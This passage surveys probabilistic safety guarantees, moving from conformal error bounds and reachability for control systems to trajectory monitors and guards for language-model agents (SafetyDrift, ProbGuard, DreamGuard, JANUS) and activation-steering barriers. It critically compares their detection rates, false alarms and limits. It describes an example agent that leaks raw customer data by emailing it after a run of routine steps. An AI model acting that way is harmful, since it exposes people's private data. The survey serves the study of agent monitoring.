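Scoring each run by its largest unscaled error gives a loose bound for early steps when errors grow over time. If a model is typically wrong by 0.1 metres at the first step and 5 metres at the last, the last step determines the score, and the bound is about 5 metres even for the first step. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) therefore rescales the errors to comparable sizes before taking the largest. Cleaveland and colleagues multiply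 the error at each step by a weight and choose the weights that give the tightest bound. They use separate runs to choose the weights, because the scores of runs that influenced the weights would not be exchangeable with the score of a new run.

They tested this on predictions of pedestrians' positions and of a simulated F-16's altitude, both up to 2.5 seconds ahead. They aimed for 95% of runs to stay within the bounds at every step.

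| Prediction | Steps | Coverage with one weighted score per run | Coverage with a separate bound for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian positions | 20 | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F-16 altitude | 25 | 95.3% | 99.3% |

Coverage far above the target means the bounds are wider than necessary. The single score gave tighter bounds in both cases. The improvement was greater for pedestrians, probably because very large errors were more common there and separate bounds have to allow for rarer errors.

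Engineers can turn an error bound into a risk estimate by comparing it with the safety margin. When every predicted position is further from the nearest obstacle than the error bound for that step, the system can collide only if an error exceeds its bound.

Engineers can also calibrate the margin directly. Each run's score is then the worst margin that the model or learned safety value predicted, minus the worst margin that occurred. Suppose the 95th smallest of 99 such scores is 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 from the next run's predicted worst margin gives a lower limit on its true worst margin, and this limit is too high in at most 5% of runs on average.

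### Conformal reachability

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) present ReCORS, a system that combines conformal error bounds with reachability analysis and trains a policy to satisfy the resulting safety check. Its dynamics model is a neural network that learns first from random actions and then, in each round of training, from runs of the latest policy. The training loss gives more weight to state variables with tight safety limits. In a cart-pole task, for example, the pole may tilt by up to 0.2 radians and the cart may move by up to 2.4 metres, so errors in the angle count for more.

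After training the model, Ma and colleagues collected 1,000 new runs for calibration. The model predicted each whole run on its own from the starting state, and they compared its predictions with what happened. The resulting bounds therefore account for both growing rollout error and any randomness in the system. The researchers tried both separate bounds for each step and the weighted score of Cleaveland and colleagues, with a permitted error rate of 10% over the whole run.

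The verification step takes another 2,000 starting states. It surrounds each predicted state with the error bound for that step, which gives a region where the real system is likely to be. A start passes if none of these regions contains an unsafe state. The paper then gives this lower bound on the probability that a whole run is safe:

(share of starts that pass − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

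N is the number of starts and δ is the permitted probability that the sample of starts is misleading. With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound can't exceed 0.83, even if every start passes. So these tests can't guarantee a failure probability below 17%, although the true probability may be much lower.

The proof also assumes that the error bounds hold with probability 1 − α from every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. The average guarantee is enough to prove a slightly weaker bound. A run can be unsafe only if its start fails the check or its errors exceed the bounds, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that a start passes minus α. With α = 0.1, if 97% of starts pass, this bound is 87%, almost the same as the original bound of 0.97 × 0.9. If 50% pass, it is 40% instead of 45%.

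Training the policy requires an error bound that changes smoothly with the network's parameters, which sorting scores doesn't provide. ReCORS therefore trains a second network to predict the size of the error from the state and action. The training objective combines the task reward with a penalty based on the worst safety violation within the predicted error. The penalty's horizon starts short and grows by one step when the policy meets the safety and coverage targets, and also after a fixed number of training rounds. ReCORS uses the predicted error only for training and the calibrated bounds for final verification.

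Ma and colleagues tested ReCORS in seven simulated settings, including lane following, drone flight and a navigation task with 72 dimensions, and compared it with five existing methods for safe reinforcement learning. On the cart and pole, ReCORS had a high verified probability of safety for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the existing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second). The paper gives most of the verified probabilities only in charts.

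On two drone tasks, two existing methods had guarantees over horizons about as long as those of ReCORS, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still. ReCORS earned much more reward on those tasks. Where another method earned more reward than ReCORS, it was much less safe. ReCORS also had very few safety violations in simulated runs far longer than those it could verify.

Here, the weighted score's guarantees were about the same as those from separate bounds for each step in most settings, and worse on one drone task. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the trained systems' errors staying about the same size throughout a run. The disadvantage of separate bounds also shrinks with more calibration runs, and 1,000 runs are enough for horizons of up to 100 steps at this error rate.

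### When the guarantee no longer applies

If the policy changes after calibration, the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. Suppose a model of the braking car underestimates the distance covered at each step by 2%, and all the calibration runs start at speed 4. The car takes 6 units to stop from that speed, so the final error is 0.12, and calibration sets the error bound at that value. Under a new policy that drives at speed 12, the car needs 66 units to stop and the error is 1.32. Every new run then exceeds the bound, even though the model and the road are the same.

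Adding a safety filter also changes the policy. UNISafe, for example, sets its threshold from recorded trajectories, and its guarantee may not hold for runs in which the filter overrides actions. Engineers should therefore freeze the policy, the filter and all thresholds before calibrating the complete system on new runs.

A changed environment has a similar effect. If no set of runs changes in probability by more than 5 percentage points, a 95% guarantee remains at least 90%. But small changes at each step add up over a run, as model errors do in a barrier function's bound on the failure probability. A change of 0.1 percentage points per step can reduce the 95% guarantee to zero after 950 steps.

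Even when conditions match those in the calibration data, a bound with good average coverage can fail often in a dangerous group of states. If 10% of runs take place on ice and the bound holds in 95% of all runs, every failure could be on ice, in which case the bound would fail in half of the icy runs. Engineers can calibrate icy and dry runs separately, but they need at least 19 runs of each kind for an error rate of 5%. They can't do this for every state of a continuous system, because almost all of its states will never appear in the calibration data.

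The same problem arises when a system acts only on favourable predictions. Suppose it drives close to obstacles only in the 10% of runs where the calibrated margin seems just large enough. All the errors could be in those runs, so half of those runs could end in a collision.

A system that replans makes a new prediction at every step, and a bound calibrated on the first prediction does not cover the later ones. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* scores each run by the largest rescaled error over all the predictions made during it. The resulting bound covers all of them, but it may be wider than one calibrated on the first prediction alone.

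### Bounds that adapt during operation

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) adjusts the bounds while the system is running. After each step, the method updates the error rate α that it uses to choose the next bound:

new α = old α + γ × (target − miss)

Here, miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast α adjusts. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α from 5% to 0.25%, which widens the next bound. Each step without a miss then raises α by 0.25 percentage points.

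This rule keeps the average miss rate close to the target over many steps, even if the environment changes. With these settings, the average miss rate over T steps differs from 5% by at most 20/T. That is at most 2 percentage points over 1,000 steps, but it can be as much as 40 points over 50 steps. Two misses in a row can push α below zero. The rule then sets an infinite bound, and the planner can't rule out any future state.

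Long-horizon predictions also delay feedback, because the error of a 50-step prediction is unknown until 50 steps later. The method therefore adjusts the current bound using the errors of predictions made 50 steps ago, and assumes that old and new errors follow the same distribution. A sudden change in the road violates this assumption when the system most needs a wider bound.

Cleaveland and colleagues consider such long-run guarantees insufficient for self-driving cars and similar systems. A low average miss rate doesn't prevent a miss at a step where it causes a crash. If engineers can take the system out of service after a change, they can instead recalibrate it on new runs, which restores the original guarantee for as long as conditions stay the same.

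## Predicting delayed risk in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as reading a file, running code or sending an email. Like the braking car, it can pass a check at every step and still end in failure. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) describe an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. It searches the customer database, reads emails containing personal details, saves them to a working file and emails the result. Each action is a normal part of the job, but the email contains the raw customer data.

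OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that checks on single actions were no longer enough for a model that worked alone for long periods, so the company added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session. In replays of a few earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. The post gives no detection rates, but researchers have published test results for several guards that try to predict such failures.

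### Markov chains fitted to past runs

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, regardless of what happened earlier. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe an agent's state by the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules assign each of the 60 combinations to one of five risk levels. For example, reading passwords puts the agent at the elevated level, and an irreversible network action after that counts as a violation. The violated level is permanent because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

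They ran the language model Claude Sonnet on 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment, producing 357 runs that averaged 8.3 steps. They counted the moves between levels in 285 of these runs to get the following probabilities for each step.

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
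| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

The failure-probability recursion uses this table to predict the risk of a violation over several steps. From the mild level, the risk is 13% within one step, 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 + 0.13 = 23.5% within two, and 46.3% within five. The five-step risk from the critical level is only 29.5%.

The mild level looks more dangerous because the chain mixes task types. Mild states came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, and every run of those tasks ended in a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain to each of four task types. In communication tasks, the five-step risk is 85.1% from the mild level and 96.9% from the elevated one. In system administration and debugging, it is below 5% from every level.

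The paper calls a state a point of no return if its five-step risk exceeds 85%. Such a state is still recoverable, because the probability describes what the agent usually does, and blocking its last email would still prevent the leak. The paper also concludes that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation, but this follows from a chain that has no state for a finished task.

The monitor looks up the risk before each action and intervenes if it exceeds a threshold. The table gives results for 72 held-out runs.

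| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain for each task type | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Language model, current action only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with three recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |

The chains gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. But an alarm on every communication or data-handling task would have detected about as many violations. Across all 357 runs, these tasks account for 180 of the 186 violations and only 20 of the 171 safe runs, so the alarm would detect 96.8% of violations, with false alarms on 11.7% of safe runs. The test therefore doesn't establish that following the trajectory detects more violations than knowing the type of task.

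Looking up a probability takes under 0.001 milliseconds, but about 15% of steps need a language model to work out the risk level. The language-model monitors in the same test took about 600 milliseconds per step. The test used recorded runs, so it did not measure how many ordinary tasks the interventions would disrupt.

### Stopping an agent or warning it

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) did measure that effect in *ProbGuard*, a system earlier called Pro2Guard. Experts define the state by yes-or-no conditions. For a household agent, these include whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. A Markov chain fitted to 30 runs per task gives the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt so that it can reconsider.

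The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini in a simulator.

| Guard | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At θ = 0.9, stopping the agent prevented almost all unsafe runs but also more than four-fifths of task completions. A warning preserved most completions but left more unsafe runs.

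In a driving simulator, the guard gave a warning before the violation in all seven test scenarios. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings for the two collision scenarios came 0.3 and 12.6 seconds ahead. Raising θ to 0.7 increased these lead times to 24 and 39 seconds, but the guard then raised an alarm on every safe drive. The check took about 100 milliseconds in the driving tests and 5 to 28 milliseconds for household models with up to 16 states.

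Thirty runs are too few to certify these probabilities. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household chains would need between 530 and 100,000 runs for 95% confidence that the estimated risk is within 10 percentage points of the true one. They also add one to the count of every permitted transition, so that unseen transitions don't get a probability of zero. If a state has three permitted successors and the unsafe one never occurred in 30 visits, the model still gives it a probability of 1/33, or 3%. Over four more visits, the estimated probability of staying safe falls to 88%, so a threshold of 0.9 can trigger on an event that nobody has observed. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would not cover errors caused by leaving an important condition out of the state.

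### DreamGuard: scores from a predicted latent state

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces hand-written states with learned ones. In its guard, a fixed language model converts the task instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network summarises the run so far in a fixed-size memory, which it updates at each step, and predicts the latent state that would follow the action.

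The guard computes two scores from that predicted state. The immediate-hazard score estimates whether the action itself would cause harm. The prefix-risk score estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. Its training target is 1 at the first hazardous action and one step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at earlier steps. The guard smooths this second score with a running average and an average over the last few steps, then combines the two averages with the hazard score:

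S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃)

p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three scores and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights. With weights of 1 and scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, S is 0.61, so several weak signals together can trigger an intervention. The guard blocks the action if the hazard score is above one threshold, and holds it if S is above another. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by conformal prediction, using the highest score in each safe calibration run. As with UNISafe, this limits false alarms on familiar data but does not limit missed hazards.

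They trained and calibrated DreamGuard on the SafetyDrift runs, then tested it with the same thresholds on three benchmarks that mainly contain immediate hazards.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift, held-out runs | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On AgentDojo, the existing guard AgentDoG-1.5 detected 76.6% of unsafe runs, almost as many as DreamGuard, with a lower false-alarm rate of 19.6%. DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs but in only 34.8% of unsafe ASSE-Security runs. The reported average lead on ASSE-Security, 0.61 steps, can't be right as defined, because it is meant to average only interventions made at least one step early.

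Prediction helped Lin and colleagues reduce false alarms. When they scored the current latent state instead of the predicted one, the false-alarm rate on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, while the detection rate stayed about the same. Removing the prefix-risk score reduced early interventions from 34.8% to 25.8%. But their example of accumulating risk shows no early warning. As an agent updated a vulnerable software package, the combined score rose to 0.34 at the second step, then fell to 0.007 by the seventh. It jumped to 0.92 only at the eighth step, when the agent proposed the web request that the benchmark labels as hazardous.

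To measure the effect on ordinary work, they attached the guard to a GPT-5.1 agent and gave it 48 unsafe cases and 52 ordinary ones from ASSE-Security. The share of unsafe cases handled safely rose from 18.8% to 72.9%, while the success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 94.2% to 90.4%, a difference of two tasks. With TS-Guard, the best alternative, the agent completed as many ordinary tasks but handled three fewer unsafe cases safely. The calibration for this test allowed alarms on up to 60% of safe runs, so the conformal bound did not guarantee such a small drop in success on ordinary tasks.

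DreamGuard adds an average delay of 25 milliseconds per check. Two guards that have a large language model reason about each action took between 5 and 19 seconds.

### JANUS: writing down what comes next

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, VANGUARD, as a guard that predicts in words what an agent will probably do next. VANGUARD reads the user's instruction and up to 6,000 characters of the run so far, and writes a short summary of its prediction. It then uses the summary and the run to choose a label of safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only the unsafe label blocks the action.

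The training data are 75,180 partial runs from simulations in which language models played both the agent and its tools. Another model, GPT-5.5, labelled each partial run and summarised how it continued. During training, the guard writes eight summaries for each partial run and makes eight judgements based on each summary. The reward for a summary is

0.5 × similarity to the actual continuation + 0.5 × average score of the judgements

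A summary with a similarity of 0.8 that leads to judgements averaging 0.5 scores 0.65, while one with a similarity of 0.6 that leads to judgements averaging 0.9 scores 0.75. The model therefore learns to predict the parts of the future that matter for safety, even if its summary is less complete.

The benchmarks measure how often an attack on the agent succeeds or the agent does something unsafe.

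| Benchmark | No guard | VANGUARD | Best other guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 7.5% | 32.3% |

On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, the agent succeeded 68.0% of the time with or without the guard. Xiong and colleagues report no comparable figure for the other benchmarks and no direct false-alarm rate, so some of the large improvement on LPS-Bench could come from blocking harmless actions. They also don't report how much delay the guard adds, but it is probably much slower than DreamGuard because it has to write a summary and a judgement at every step.

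Leaving out the summary during operation raised the average rate of unsafe outcomes on three benchmarks from 7.2% to 12.3% and reduced success on ordinary tasks to 55.7%. Giving the guard a summary of the actual continuation lowered the unsafe rate only from 7.2% to 5.2%, so most of the remaining failures were not due to poor forecasts. Each version was trained only once, so the effect of chance is unknown.

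The guard also needs much of the run as input. On LPS-Bench, 49.8% of outcomes were unsafe when it was given only the first quarter of the run, 27.9% when given half, and 7.5% when given all of it. On AgentDojo, the guard reduced the unsafe rate only from 16.6% to 14.1% when given the first quarter.

### What carries over from cars and robots

The probability recursion works for any system with suitable states, and engineers still have to count whole runs rather than steps. A guard also changes the agent's policy, as a safety filter does, so a Markov chain fitted to an unguarded agent does not describe how the agent behaves after it reads a warning.

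Choosing the state is much harder for an agent. The car's distance and speed determine its next position, but there is no agreed list of what determines an agent's next action. Dhodapkar and Pishori predicted the next risk level correctly 75.3% of the time from the current level and 81.6% when they added the previous one, so the current level leaves out relevant history. (The extra history did not improve detection of violations.)

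Language-model agents also have no agreed measure of distance to failure. A unit of spare distance means the same on every road, but a classifier score of 0.5 may mean different things on different tasks. This may be one reason DreamGuard's fixed thresholds gave false-alarm rates from 4% to 29%.

People also disagree about where failure begins. Two reviewers of the ASSE-Security runs chose the same first hazardous step in only 79.6% of cases. Dhodapkar and Pishori's rules are based on which tool the agent used and ignore what it sent, so an email with every personal detail removed can still count as a leak. Refusing any action that would complete a violation under those rules would make the remaining states control-invariant, but this guarantee would cover only labeled violations, which can differ from actual leaks.

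An agent's dynamics depend partly on people and other software. A colleague may forward an email or a user may change the instructions, and neither follows a fixed rule that engineers can estimate once. VANGUARD learned from tools simulated by a language model, so its forecasts may be wrong when real tools respond differently. Stopping is not always safe, because a household agent that has turned on the stove and stops outside the kitchen leaves it on.

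None of these guards comes with a proof that the agent will stay safe. The evidence for them is their accuracy on particular benchmarks, and that accuracy may not hold for other agents, tools or attackers.

### Barriers and reachability for generated text

Researchers have tried to get stronger guarantees for the narrower problem of keeping a language model from generating harmful text. The state is the model's internal activations, a long list of numbers that changes as the model writes.

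*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) defines the failure set as the internal representations of harmful responses and uses a trained classifier as the safety margin. It then uses a reachability calculation to look for unrecoverable states, from which every available correction still leads to a harmful response within the horizon. The boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states is only as accurate as the classifier and the model of how the internal representations change.

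*BarrierSteer* (2026) uses classifiers of a language model's internal state as control barrier functions. It adjusts the activations during generation to satisfy several safety constraints at once, without changing the model's weights. In experiments on several language model families, it substantially reduced unsafe responses. Its guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property. If a classifier rates a harmful response as safe, the method can satisfy every constraint and still produce that response.

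*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (October 2026) presents a filter that is meant to keep a toxicity score at least a fixed distance below its limit. The filter solves a small quadratic program to correct the model's internal state. Under the paper's conditions, a trajectory that starts outside the forbidden margin never enters it, even with disturbances up to a calculated size.

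This guarantee assumes a smooth classifier and an idealised language model whose state changes continuously. Real models write one word or part of a word at a time, so the score can jump between checks, and the paper leaves guarantees for such steps to future work. A small simulation showed the extra clearance but did not confirm the tolerance to disturbances, and the paper makes no claims about deployed models. Even a perfect limit on toxicity would not have stopped the agent from emailing customer data, because the email need not have contained toxic language.
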